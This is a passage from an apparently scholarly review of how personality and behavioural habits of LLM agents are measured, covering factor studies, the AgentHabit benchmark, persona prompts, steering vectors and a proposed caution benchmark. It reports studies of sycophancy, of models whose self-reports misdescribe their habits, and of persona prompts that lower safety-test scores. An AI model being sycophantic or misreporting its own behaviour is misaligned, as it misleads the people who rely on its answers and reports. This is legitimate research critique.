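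"Absolutist" is the least stable factor. When the researchers left out software engineering, its match with the original factor fell to .61 on an index where .95 or more means the same factor. When they left out dialogue, no factor matched it. Claude Opus 4.5 also seems to appear twice in the published scores, once under its plain name and once with a release date. The two entries score 2.38 and −0.66 on this factor, three standard deviations apart. If both are the same model, the score depends heavily on which runs are in the sample.

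Real differences in wording may not be what people mean by personality. Newer models score much lower on "responsible" (a correlation of −.68 with release date) and "energetic" (−.53). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent tasks rewards terse writing, so a developer could probably change these scores by changing the house style. Style matters to people who read an agent's messages all day, but they can't tell from it whether the agent will take a risk or admit a mistake.

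The planful factor is more clearly linked to results, since more planful models completed more tasks (.38). Zhao and colleagues say planning directly aids success. But newer models also score higher on planning (.42) and are generally more capable, so planning and success could rise together without one causing the other. An experiment that changed how much one model planned would be better evidence.

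### Comparison with self-reported traits

Four of the factors seem to match a Big Five trait, and Zhao and colleagues checked whether the models' questionnaire scores on those traits predicted the matching factors. Extraversion correlated at .07 with "energetic", and conscientiousness at .12 with "planful". Agreeableness correlated at −.20 with "responsible", the opposite of the expected direction. Conscientiousness predicted "deliberate", its other counterpart, no better. Across all 30 combinations of trait and factor, the correlations averaged .11 in size, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

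This comparison uses far more models than most earlier ones. The published p-values imply about 65 models, which is enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one, because the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .07 runs from about −.18 to .31.

The low correlations also depend on the names given to the factors. Extraversion is supposed to match "energetic", but that factor mostly reflects phrases such as "let me check". A model's report of its extraversion could be accurate and still not predict how often it writes such phrases while installing software. The low correlations are good evidence that Big Five scores don't describe how agents work and write in these tasks. They are weaker evidence that the models misreport themselves, since nobody asked the models whether they state plans or say "great".

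### Habits on everyday tasks

In *AGENTHABIT*, a second bottom-up study, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) did ask models about the behaviours they measured. (Song also led the study that compared questionnaires with the probability of realistic replies.) They studied how agents handle everyday requests that have several reasonable solutions. For example, when a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asks which device the child has, while GPT gives instructions for several devices. Neither approach is wrong, so a success score would not show the difference.

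The researchers first had eight models complete 17 tasks three times each, giving 408 runs. Three of them read every run, spending more than 20 hours each, and three language models read the runs too. Together, these readers proposed 716 ways in which the agents differed. The researchers merged duplicates and removed differences that didn't recur across tasks, which left 23 behavioural axes. Each axis has a definition, a set of labels and a rule for choosing between them. One axis records whether an agent asks the user questions before its first answer, afterwards, both, or never.

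The researchers tested the axes on 408 new runs of 17 other tasks. A simple classifier used the labels for a run to identify which of two models had produced it. It was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% using the action scheme of Gao and colleagues and 50% by guessing. But the new runs came from the same eight models, and the researchers had chosen axes on which those models differed. As in A-B-D, this selection makes success more likely, although here the tasks were new.

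The AgentHabit benchmark has 86 further tasks. Eighteen models, ten of them new to the study, completed each task three times, for a total of 4,644 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol played the user, and Qwen3.8-27B labelled every run on every axis without being given the name of the model that produced it. A model's profile is the share of its runs that received each label.

In these profiles, GPT and Claude models, apart from their smaller versions, usually state their assumptions when a request leaves something out. Qwen and Google models more often make assumptions without saying so, which could lead someone without a car to book a hotel that is only reachable by road. Claude models tend to suggest several next steps after answering, while Qwen models often suggest none.

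The labels are also more trustworthy than those in A-B-D. Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 83.5% of 364 cases. The published kappa of .83 is probably too high, because it implies chance agreement of only about 4%. The calculation could have pooled the labels from all 23 axes, even though a judge working on one axis can't choose a label from another. If chance agreement within an axis were a third, kappa would be about .75, which is still good.

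### How recognisable the profiles are

To test whether profiles depend on particular tasks, Song and colleagues divided the 86 tasks at random into two sets and built a profile of each model from each set. They matched every profile from the first set with the most similar one from the second. With half the tasks in each set, 89.9% of the profiles matched the right model, and all of them matched a model from the right family. When the first set had only 10% of the tasks, about nine, 80.2% matched the right model. Random guessing among the 18 models would be right 5.6% of the time.

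This is better evidence of recurrence than a split-half correlation within one task, because the two profiles come from different tasks. But it doesn't show that all 23 axes are stable. A few strong habits, such as heavy use of emoji, could identify a model while its other habits changed from task to task. All the tasks also used the same instructions, four tools and simulated user, so the models might be harder to recognise in another harness.

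The 23 axes don't appear to reduce to a few broad traits. Knowing an agent's label on one axis reduces the uncertainty about its label on another by only 3.4% on average. Song and colleagues calculated this across runs, where chance variation can hide a relationship between models' average tendencies. With only 18 models, they couldn't have tested for such a relationship reliably.

### Whether models can name their own habits

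For 14 of the models, Song and colleagues turned each axis into a multiple-choice question about the assistant's typical behaviour. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. The option a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, ranging from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The researchers compare the average with 33.3%, the score for choosing among the options at random, but a model can beat that without any self-knowledge. Suppose, as an invented example, that 9 of the 14 models share the same most common behaviour on a typical axis. Someone who always names that behaviour will be right 64% of the time without knowing anything about a particular model. The models do have much in common, since the profiles of two models overlap by 80% on average.

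The most common behaviour across the other models would therefore be a better baseline than uniform guessing, and the self-reports might not beat it. If they didn't, that would fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' self-reports show little about how the models differ from one another.

The measure also gives no credit for some near misses. If an agent asks questions before answering in 51% of its runs and never asks in the other 49%, a model that reports "never" scores zero. Comparing the models' full set of answers with their full profiles would be fairer. To find out whether self-reports help people choose between models, researchers would also have to check whether the models that report a habit more often show it more often.

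### Changing a model's habits

Song and colleagues then tried to change the profiles. On each axis, they told Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, to adopt its rarest behaviour. The average frequency of these behaviours rose from 3.6% to 23.0%, and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller Gemma 4 12B.

The average hides large differences. These are some of the results for the 31B model:

| Requested behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
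|---|---|---|
| Extensive use of decorative symbols | 16.5% | 98.4% |
| Searching the web only after the first full answer | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| Citing sources throughout the answer | 4.1% | 6.6% |

Adding symbols only requires changing the text, while citing sources throughout requires searching and keeping track of where each piece of information came from. The habits that were easy to change in one Gemma model were also easy to change in the other (a correlation of .91), but both models are from the same family, so this is little evidence about other models. Asking for the rarest behaviour is also a hard test, and developers will often want a smaller change.

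Training on another model's runs barely moved the profile towards that model's. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile differed most from Gemma's. One method trained Gemma to reproduce Opus's responses, and the other trained it to prefer Opus's runs to its own. The similarity between the two profiles was .604 before training, .601 after the first method and .607 after the second, and neither change was significant.

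This could mean that habits are hard to train into a model or that the training set was too small. Opus had completed 258 benchmark runs, three for each task. The trained models' profiles had similarities of only .908 and .932 with the original Gemma profile, so the training may have changed some habits without making them more like Opus's.

### The same pattern in different formats

AgentHabit keeps the task format constant, whereas Liu and colleagues varied it across 3,200 written scenarios in a study published in August 2026. The study tests how far a model's profile stays the same when the model goes from saying what it would do, to giving advice, to carrying out a task. It isn't bottom-up, because they took its 20 behavioural patterns from human questionnaires on subjects such as risk and impulsiveness.

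Across nine models, profiles from different formats correlated at .76 on average, ranging from .37 to .97. The correlation was highest between the two advice formats (.89) and lower between first-person choices and tasks (.63). A profile based on what a model says it would do therefore predicts its behaviour in a task imperfectly, even when both formats measure the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues also found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between these profiles and the matching questionnaires. The gap was largest, at 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset, where the models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed. Such gaps are hard to interpret because the two measures use different scales. For example, if a rating of 4 on a five-point scale counts as 75%, a model that accurately rates itself 4, for "fairly organised", and always chooses the organised option (100%)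 has a gap of 25 points.

In the second part of the study, the researchers looked for ways to control the patterns by changing the model's internal activity. For each pattern, they wrote pairs of texts for the same scenario, one expressing each side of the pattern. They recorded the model's internal activity on both, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences. The result is a steering vector, which they call a Behavioral Mode Axis. Adding it to the model's activity pushes behaviour toward one side of the pattern, and subtracting it does the reverse.

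On average across seven models and 20 patterns, the models chose the side the vector favours 21.3% of the time without steering, 82.7% with the vector added and 9.6% with it subtracted. Vectors built from first-person scenarios also worked when the model carried out tasks, although the total range was smaller, at 67.4 percentage points compared with 79.6 for first-person choices. This shows that changing a model's internal activity can change its choices, but not that the same kind of internal difference explains why one model is normally more organised than another.

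A choice alone can be a poor measure of a trait. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B had to decide what to do with six bags of mixed groceries, it normally chose to organise them. With a vector built from the reasons for each option, it chose to leave them in the bags because this felt "more spontaneous and flexible". With a vector built from final answers, it made the same choice, but the reason it gave was that it couldn't be bothered. A test that recorded only the choice would give both answers the same score for organisation, though the first expresses flexibility and the second sounds more like laziness.

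### Consistency from task to task

Researchers can also measure how consistent an agent is overall, without naming any of its traits. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix software problems. They described each attempt with 12 features, such as its length and the share of steps with errors, and trained a statistical model to predict success from them. For each attempt, they calculated how far each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Two attempts count as similar if the same features push the prediction in the same directions and in similar proportions. A similarity score of 1 means the patterns match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposites.

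| Agent | Similarity across all attempts | Similarity across attempts at the same task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .833 | .807 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .766 | .564 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | .814 | .897 | 25% |
| Llama 405B | .071 | .348 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | .065 | .305 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | .086 | .319 | 15% |

The second figure for GPT-4o comes from only four tasks. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the Llama agents behave fairly similarly when they repeat a task but have no stable strategy across tasks. GPT-4o and Llama 405B solved about the same share of tasks, even though they differed in consistency.

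The Llama scores may also be low because the method measures each feature's effect relative to the average of all the attempts, and the Llama agents supplied 56% of them, which pulls the average towards those agents. An agent close to the average can look erratic because of small changes between attempts. Suppose two features change the prediction by .5 and .1 in one attempt and by .4 and .2 in another. The similarity between the two attempts is .96. If the effects for a more typical agent are .05 and −.05 in one attempt and −.05 and .05 in the next, the attempts differ by the same amount as before, but their similarity is −1.

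There are other reasons for caution. When the researchers compared the original features directly, all six agents scored between .28 and .54, and the Claude and GPT agents no longer scored higher than the others. The researchers acknowledge that all the Llama agents ran in the same harness, which could explain part of the gap. The measure would also count an agent as inconsistent if it sensibly adapted its approach to different bugs.

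Repeating a single task avoids that last problem. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports 8,000 runs of four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Accuracy was 82 to 87% on questions where a model took at most two different paths, and 41 to 65% where it took four or more. The difference remained after controlling for question difficulty, so disagreement between runs can be a sign that an answer may be wrong. Agreement is a less reliable sign of a correct answer on harder tasks. Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, found that in 71% of its failures, Claude had misinterpreted the task in the same way in every run.

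## Assigning a personality by prompt

A researcher can assign a model a personality with a persona prompt instead of looking for one it already has. Some prompts name the trait ("You are an extremely agreeable person"), some list adjectives, and others sketch a character, such as a retired teacher who dislikes conflict. Developers use them to give a chatbot a warm manner or to give simulated people different personalities.

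In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues object to "heuristic prompting," in which a researcher writes a prompt that seems likely to produce a trait, gives the same model a questionnaire, and takes a higher score as proof that the prompt worked.

### Prompts that contain the answers

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model low in conscientiousness by telling it to match a description with ten adjectives, including "extremely messy", "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless". They then asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how accurately the statement "I get chores done right away" described it. A model that understands the prompt will answer 1 whether or not it would put off work.

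The prompt is close to a summary of the questionnaire, because its adjectives come from a list that matches pairs of opposites to the questionnaire's 30 narrower traits. A specialist in psychological testing wrote new pairs for any traits that had none. Fitz and colleagues report that their low, medium and high prompts reliably moved scores towards 1, 3 and 5 respectively.

Effects measured this way can be very large. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's scores with high and low personas differed by 4.2 to 6.3 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, even a difference of 4.2 means that the two groups' scores overlap by less than 4%.

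A questionnaire is still a useful check that the model has interpreted the prompt correctly, because testing its behaviour would be pointless if its self-description hadn't changed. But using the questionnaire as evidence of a new personality is circular. The same objection applies to the social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues collected.

### Two personas and two tasks

Han and colleagues tested whether personas also change behaviour in tasks that don't mention the trait. They gave their 12 instruction-tuned models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy with the moral dilemmas, in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. They expected this persona to make the models give in more often. They also gave the models a self-regulated persona and measured risk-taking with the card game, where they expected the models to turn over fewer cards.

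They wrote each persona in three ways, following three earlier studies:

- "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate."
- An instruction to respond in a way that matches a description, followed by "I'm agreeable, supportive, compassionate."
- An instruction to adopt this identity and answer "in strict accordance" with it.

Each format had three versions with slightly different adjectives. The self-regulated persona used words such as "disciplined", "persistent" and "goal-oriented".

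The obvious analysis would compare average scores with and without the persona. Han and colleagues reversed the question, as they had with instruction tuning, and used a logistic regression to predict from the scores whether a persona was present. If agreeable personas made models give in much more often, a run with a high sycophancy score would probably be a persona run. If the persona made no difference, the score would be useless for guessing. These are the coefficients for the three prompt formats:

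| Persona | Score used to detect it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | about 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | about 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported conscientiousness | about 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

A coefficient of 3.6 means that an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplies the odds of a persona by about 37. A coefficient of 0.32 multiplies them by about 1.4. None of the risk-taking results was significant.

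The sycophancy results were less uniform. At least one of the three formats gave a highly significant coefficient, presumably the one with 0.32, but the paper's introduction quotes only 0.03, which wasn't significant. If each group had the same number of runs, 0.32 would correspond to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which is small for an explicit instruction.

The self-report and behaviour coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the self-report regressions included all six traits at once, while the behaviour regressions used a single score. Logistic coefficients also grow very quickly as two groups separate, and would become infinite if the groups didn't overlap. The reversed regression shows that self-reports predict the persona much better than these tasks do, but the difference in averages would show more clearly how much self-reports and behaviour each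 changed.

A pooled coefficient near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. If the agreeable persona made half the models give in more often and the other half less often, the sycophancy score would poorly predict whether a persona was present. This is plausible because self-reported agreeableness had been associated with less conformity in the small models and more in the large ones.

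### Whether the tasks suit the personas

Two tasks are too few to show that persona prompts don't change behaviour, especially because Han and colleagues chose the two with the most counterintuitive results in their previous experiment. Both tasks also restrict the reply to a number or to "yes" or "no", which limits how much a persona could affect it.

It isn't clear that agreeableness should raise conformity on moral dilemmas. Some of the human studies behind this expectation are about people trying to impress interviewers, which is quite different from changing one's mind about whether to sacrifice someone. The persona is also "compassionate" and "empathetic", so a model that refuses to let one person die to save five might hold its position when the user disagrees. The persona could also change the model's first answer without changing how often it switches, and the sycophancy score would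 not reflect this.

The card game has a similar problem. The model's instructions are to earn as many points as possible, so a disciplined, goal-oriented player should work out the best number of cards to turn over. If the model normally turns over fewer, self-regulation should make it turn over more.

Later experiments suggest the gap isn't limited to these two tasks. Yang and colleagues used 11 tasks and found a similar gap in most of their models. Kocielnik and colleagues tried character sketches, which didn't close the gap either.

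Other studies find that persona prompts clearly affect behaviour, but they measure very different things. Some measure how a model writes, some what it chooses in a game or negotiation, and some how well it does a task.

### How the model writes

Wording is probably the easiest thing to change with a personality prompt. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold 1,080 ten-turn conversations in English and another 1,080 in Japanese. They varied the trait in the prompt (none, or one of the Big Five at a high level), the role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and the style (unspecified, emotional or rational). Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality conveyed by GPT-5.2's messages.

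They estimated how much of the variation in these ratings each part of the prompt explained. The figures for English, leaving out combined effects, were:

| Trait rated | Trait prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The style instruction affected how conscientious the model seemed far more than the trait prompt did. A rational style made it seem more conscientious, even though the style instruction doesn't mention being organised or reliable. Anyone who judges personality from wording could therefore think a trait has changed when only the tone has.

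Some trait prompts may have had small effects partly because the study tested only prompts for high levels of each trait, and a model that already sounds agreeable can't sound much more so. A prompt for low agreeableness might have had a much larger effect. The ratings come entirely from language models. A second judge, o3-mini, agreed well with Gemini on neuroticism (a correlation of .90) but less well on agreeableness (.50), and agreement between models doesn't show what human readers would think.

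Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, tested the same trait prompts in a friendly chat, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision and a conversation with someone upset. On the word-counting program LIWC, agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, while disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7. Surprisingly, scores in the angry dispute were almost the same as in the friendly chat. Ratings from an LLM judge that knew the setting varied more, with the clearest differences between high-trait and low-trait personas in the chat and the joint decision.

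### What the model chooses

Han, Kwon and Gratch also recorded choices in two of the settings. In the refund dispute, the agent with the personality was a buyer who initially asked for a full refund. Highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of it by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers mostly stayed below 10%. In the joint decision, two agents had to agree on the order in which to save five artworks from a fire, starting from opposite rankings. The agents reached agreement in the following share of conversations:

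| Trait | Artworks, high and low | Refund, high and low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 90%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Conscientiousness | 50%, 60% | 10%, 0% |
| Extraversion | 80%, 40% | 10%, 20% |
| Agreeableness | 90%, 70% | 20%, 0% |
| Neuroticism | 90%, 30% | 0%, 10% |

All of these percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten conversations per condition. With so few, the difference between 90% and 30% for neuroticism would be significant by itself, but neither difference for agreeableness would be. The neuroticism result also conflicts with the researchers' summary of the refund dispute, which describes emotionally stable agents as more willing to compromise. An anxious character may give in easily when the other agent is friendly and become rigid in a dispute, but confirming this would require a larger test.

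The refund result contradicts any general claim that persona prompts only change self-description. But the prompt described agreeable buyers as "cooperative" and disagreeable ones as "argumentative" and "hostile", which is almost an instruction on how to negotiate. Han and colleagues also used "cooperative" in some of their agreeable personas and found little effect on moral dilemmas, where it isn't obvious what a cooperative character should do. The two results may therefore differ because the adjectives apply more directly to negotiation than to moral dilemmas.

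Gambles are a better test because most trait adjectives don't mention them. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, offered GPT-4o a series of gambles and asked for the smallest sum it would accept instead of each one. They then estimated how the model values money:

value of a gain = gain^α

When α is 1, doubling a gain doubles its value, and the model is neutral about risk. Below 1, it is averse to risk. For a 50% chance of $100, a model with an α of 1 would accept $50 instead of the gamble, and one with an α of .88 would accept about $45. (This assumes that it treats the probabilities at face value. The full model also allows for distorted probabilities and has separate parameters for losses.)

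The level of openness in the prompt correlated at .63 with α, so more open personas took more risks for gains, as more open people tend to do. Extraversion correlated more weakly (.28), and the other three traits had no significant correlation. However, the prompts never made GPT-4o seek risk for gains, so a simulation that needs a reckless investor couldn't rely on them.

The same method gave the opposite result in the older GPT-4 Turbo, where more openness was associated with less risk-taking for gains. Changing the intensity of one set of adjectives had roughly the expected effect, but switching from low-openness to high-openness adjectives did not. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have responded to the particular words rather than to a single idea of openness.

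More direct wording gives better control. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared Big Five statements with prompts that described an attitude to risk, such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". The researchers fitted a parameter to the agents' choices, and its rank correlation with the persona level was .92 to .93 for the direct prompts and .88 for the Big Five statements. The direct prompts also covered a wider range of the parameter (0.00 to 1.35, compared with 0.07 to 0.92). As a side effect, the Big Five statements shifted parameters for how the agents learned. Direct prompts are therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a cautious agent, but a researcher who uses them learns little about whether personality generalises.

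### Choosing a partner

Choosing a colleague is even further removed from the wording of a persona prompt. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick one of six agents to help with a task. Five of the descriptions each stressed one Big Five trait, and the sixth was balanced. The researchers told Haiku that all six had identical abilities. With no assigned persona, Haiku chose the conscientious agent in 103 of 150 trials, the open one in 33 and the neurotic one in 14. It never chose the other three.

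The researchers then prompted Haiku to adopt one of the five personalities. When assigned the conscientious personality, Haiku chose the conscientious agent only 28.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% when it had no assigned personality. It usually picked the neurotic or the open agent instead, often reasoning that a careful planner needed someone to spot risks or suggest ideas. Across all five personalities, Haiku chose the agent that matched its assigned personality in 11.1% of trials, below the 16.7% expected by chance.

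This is good evidence that a persona can change a choice the prompt doesn't mention, but weaker evidence that the model has acquired the trait. Picking a creative partner isn't especially conscientious, and according to the persona description, this character can be slow to depart from a plan. Haiku may have chosen the partner to make up for that weakness. The study also tested only one model, on only 15 tasks repeated many times.

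### How well the model does a task

Fitz and colleagues applied their personality prompts to standard tests of knowledge and safety. Prompting for low conscientiousness lowered scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 percentage points in the three models they discuss, a far larger effect than Han and colleagues found.

The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell substantially. Most of the safety tests are multiple-choice, so a model playing an "extremely careless" person may pick wrong answers on all of them. In that case, a low score on an ethics test would reflect careless answering rather than a willingness to act unethically. One of the tests, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build dangerous weapons, so a lower score on it could just as well count as an improvement in safety.

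A persona that combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism gave clearer results. It lowered commonsense morality scores by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 points in Llama 3 70B, but lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points. General carelessness can't easily explain that pattern. However, a model told to be irresponsible and disagreeable may interpret this as an instruction to give immoral answers. It is also unclear why adding two more undesirable traits would remove most of the drop in MMLU scores.

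High extraversion had a smaller effect, lowering the three models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 4.6 to 9.4 points. General knowledge changed little. This result is more interesting than the larger one because a prompt to be outgoing doesn't imply believing myths. But it was one of many combinations of trait and test, and Fitz and colleagues used a single prompt format. They acknowledge that small changes in wording could alter the results.

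Personas can also affect teams of agents. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) varied agents' agreeableness in three kinds of work. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, disagreeable teams reached up to 66% fewer milestones when developing research ideas and rarely agreed when bargaining, but their coding suffered much less. One explanation is that code has to meet the same requirements regardless of how the agents treat each other.

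In *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) tested 78 team profiles on 659 programming and code review tasks and found that the choice of profile substantially affected performance. The profiles combined personality with emotions, work styles and roles, so the overall effect can't be attributed to personality alone.

The AgentHabit study told models to adopt their rarest behaviours and found that an agent's habits can be harder to change than its tone.

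### Changing internal activity instead

Researchers can also try to produce a trait without a persona prompt, by changing the model's internal activity while it writes. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for traits including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They used "persona vectors", which are steering vectors built from a model's activity under opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be candid.

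For their main behavioural check, they asked the model questions designed to bring out the trait, and an LLM judge scored how strongly each written answer expressed it. They also compared the judge's decisions with people's. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, since the model has to flatter someone rather than say that it does. But the questions were written to elicit the trait, so a high score doesn't show that the model would also be sycophantic when reviewing code or negotiating a price.

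Liu and colleagues also checked the models' choices. One check was whether a vector built from first-person scenarios still worked when the models carried out tasks. Few persona studies test whether an effect carries over to a new format in this way.

A vector avoids one weakness of persona prompts, because the conversation contains no list of adjectives for the model to repeat in a questionnaire. But its effect still depends on how the trait is defined. If the instructions used to create a sycophancy vector treat politeness as flattery, the vector will probably make the model more polite as well.

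### Controls for a persona study

A persona study needs a neutral control prompt about as long as the persona prompt. Han and colleagues compared their persona prompts with their usual system prompts, none of which asked the model to play a character, so any effect they found could have come from role-play in general rather than from the assigned personality. A better control would be a character with no relevant personality traits, such as "You are a character who is tall, left-handed and Canadian".

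Asking for a medium level of a trait can also change a model's behaviour. When Fitz and colleagues told Llama 4 to be neither high nor low in agreeableness, its TruthfulQA score rose by 9.2 points. If a highly agreeable persona had produced the same gain, a researcher comparing it only with the ordinary prompt would have attributed the gain to high agreeableness.

The descriptions should also be equally flattering. Words such as "cold" and "harsh" describe a disagreeable person but are also insults, and Keluskar and colleagues warn that using them mixes the trait with a generally negative tone. Wang and colleagues addressed this by giving every description one strength and one weakness.

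The outcome should be a behaviour that the prompt doesn't name. For example, a researcher could tell an agent to be organised and disciplined, then record whether it backs up a file before overwriting it. To see how much of the effect comes from personality, they could add a third group of agents told directly to make backups. They should decide in advance which result would count as more conscientious, since almost any change can look like personality afterwards.

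Several tasks are needed because a trait has to recur across situations. If an agreeable persona makes a buyer accept a smaller refund, it should also affect how the model divides a budget or responds to a colleague's bad idea. In some of the tasks, the trait should lead to a worse result, so that a general improvement or decline in performance isn't mistaken for a change in personality.

Finally, researchers should test the persona again later in the conversation. Fitz and colleagues cite research in which models followed their original instructions less closely as a dialogue went on. A buyer that concedes 40% of a refund at the start might concede only 15% after thirty messages about something else. Repeating the questionnaire at the same point would show whether the model still describes itself as agreeable after it has stopped acting that way.

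## What a behaviourally validated benchmark must measure

A behaviourally validated benchmark must show that a trait score from one set of tasks predicts how a model behaves in others. Existing benchmarks do part of this. ActTraitBench has only one task per facet, AgentHabit gives every model the same tools and instructions, and A-B-D relies on runs that other people collected for other purposes. The caution benchmark proposed below is based on the evidence but is not a published standard. Nobody has run it, and most of its cut-offs are judgement calls that researchers should set before collecting data.

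### Defining caution by acts and situations

People call a model cautious when it refuses requests, adds warnings or checks before it acts, but these habits may have little to do with each other. The benchmark should define a cautious model more narrowly, as one that takes an easy step to reduce the risk when an action could cause a serious loss that is hard to undo. Backing up a file before overwriting it counts as caution under this definition, but adding disclaimers or refusing a harmless request does not. The Columbia Card Task doesn't test this trait, because losing points harms nobody and stopping early means giving up potential points.

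In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records and keeping a human trait's name only if the measure works the same way in models and people. By that rule, the published score should be called something like "protective steps", and "caution" is used here as shorthand.

Each task has two versions that differ only in what is at stake. For example:

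| Task | Protective step | Version with little at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Free up disk space | Copies the files or asks before deleting them | The system can recreate the files |
| Pay an invoice with new bank details | Asks the user to confirm the details | The user has already confirmed them |
| Change a customer database | Tries the change on a copy | The database is itself a copy |
| Book a flight for a meeting that may move | Asks about the date or picks a refundable ticket | Every ticket is refundable |
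| Advise on a child's dose of medicine | Asks for the child's weight | The user gives the weight and the prescribed dose |

The score for a task is:

caution = share of high-stakes runs with a protective step − share of low-stakes runs with one

A model that backs up valuable files in 70% of runs and temporary files in 10% scores 60 points, the difference between the two rates. A model that backs up everything scores 0, because it makes backups regardless of the risk. A developer who only wants to avoid losing files would still prefer the second model, so the benchmark should report both rates as well as the difference.

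Brennan and Cheong (2026) make a similar argument about sycophancy in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*. They want every conversation in which a user pressures the model to have a calm version for comparison, because sycophancy is a change in behaviour.

Subtracting lowers reliability because the difference contains the random error of both shares. If each share has a reliability of .80 and the two correlate at .50 across models, the difference has a reliability of only (.80 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .60. More tasks and runs can make up for this.

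To check the definition, two people should separately mark the protective steps in the same 50 runs. The definition fails if their kappa is below about .60, because people who disagree about what caution looks like can't score it reliably. The automatic labels in A-B-D would fail this test, since their kappa with a person's labels was .30.

### Ten unlike tasks, eight runs each

Suppose models' scores on any two tasks correlate at .30, so that one task has a reliability of .30 as a measure of general caution. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it takes ten such tasks to reach a combined reliability of .80. If the tasks correlated at only .15, it would take 23.

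The assumption of .30 is plausible but not guaranteed. Zhao and colleagues found average correlations of .30 to .73 between different kinds of task, but they had discarded every feature that fell below .30.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are comparable, with similar correlations between any two of them. Ten tasks about deleting files would probably correlate much more strongly and produce a very reliable score, but that score would measure only how a model deletes files. The tasks should therefore differ in subject, tools and the kind of protective step.

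Extra runs can't replace extra tasks. Suppose the variance in scores has three parts: 3 units from general caution, 5 from tendencies that only appear in one task, and 16 from chance differences between runs. (A run here means a pair, one at high stakes and one at low stakes.) The reliability of the score as a measure of general caution is then:

- one task, eight runs: 3 / (3 + 5 + 16/8) = .30
- one task, 80 runs: 3 / (3 + 5 + 16/80) = .37
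- ten tasks, eight runs each: 3 / (3 + 5/10 + 16/80) = .81

The last two designs need the same number of runs. With a single task, reliability cannot exceed 3/8, however many times the researcher repeats the task.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeats. Lin points out that a model's output can still vary because of small numerical differences in the computation, changes to the provider's systems and unannounced updates.

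If the average correlation between tasks is close to zero, the benchmark has not found a general trait. It might still measure several narrower ones, such as care with files and care with money, in which case the researchers should publish a separate score for each.

### Changing the wording, tools and length

The eight runs should differ in wording, harness and conversation length. Two versions of each make eight combinations, one for each run. Lin cites research in which models' moral judgements changed considerably when a label such as "Case 1" became "(A)".

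In the long version of each task, the risky step could come after thirty messages of routine work, since a model's behaviour can drift as a conversation goes on.

The ranking of models by caution should stay roughly the same across all eight runs, though each model's behaviour can vary. A model may sensibly ask fewer questions when the tools let it undo a mistake. In the example with variances of 3, 5 and 16, models' ten-task scores in the two harnesses would correlate at about .90 if the harness made no difference to the ranking. A correlation below about .50 would count as failure, because the score would then describe a combination of model and harness.

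With 85 models, the design requires 85 × 10 × 8 × 2 = 13,600 runs, about half as many as Zhao and colleagues analysed.

### Scoring by counts and by blind raters

Software can find many protective steps in the record of a run, such as a copy command before a deletion. Counting them is easy and doesn't depend on how pleasant a reply sounds, but a count can measure the wrong thing. Contreras counted phrases that usually signal a refusal and found that models with more of them seemed less guarded to human raters (a correlation of −.42), so he didn't use that count as evidence.

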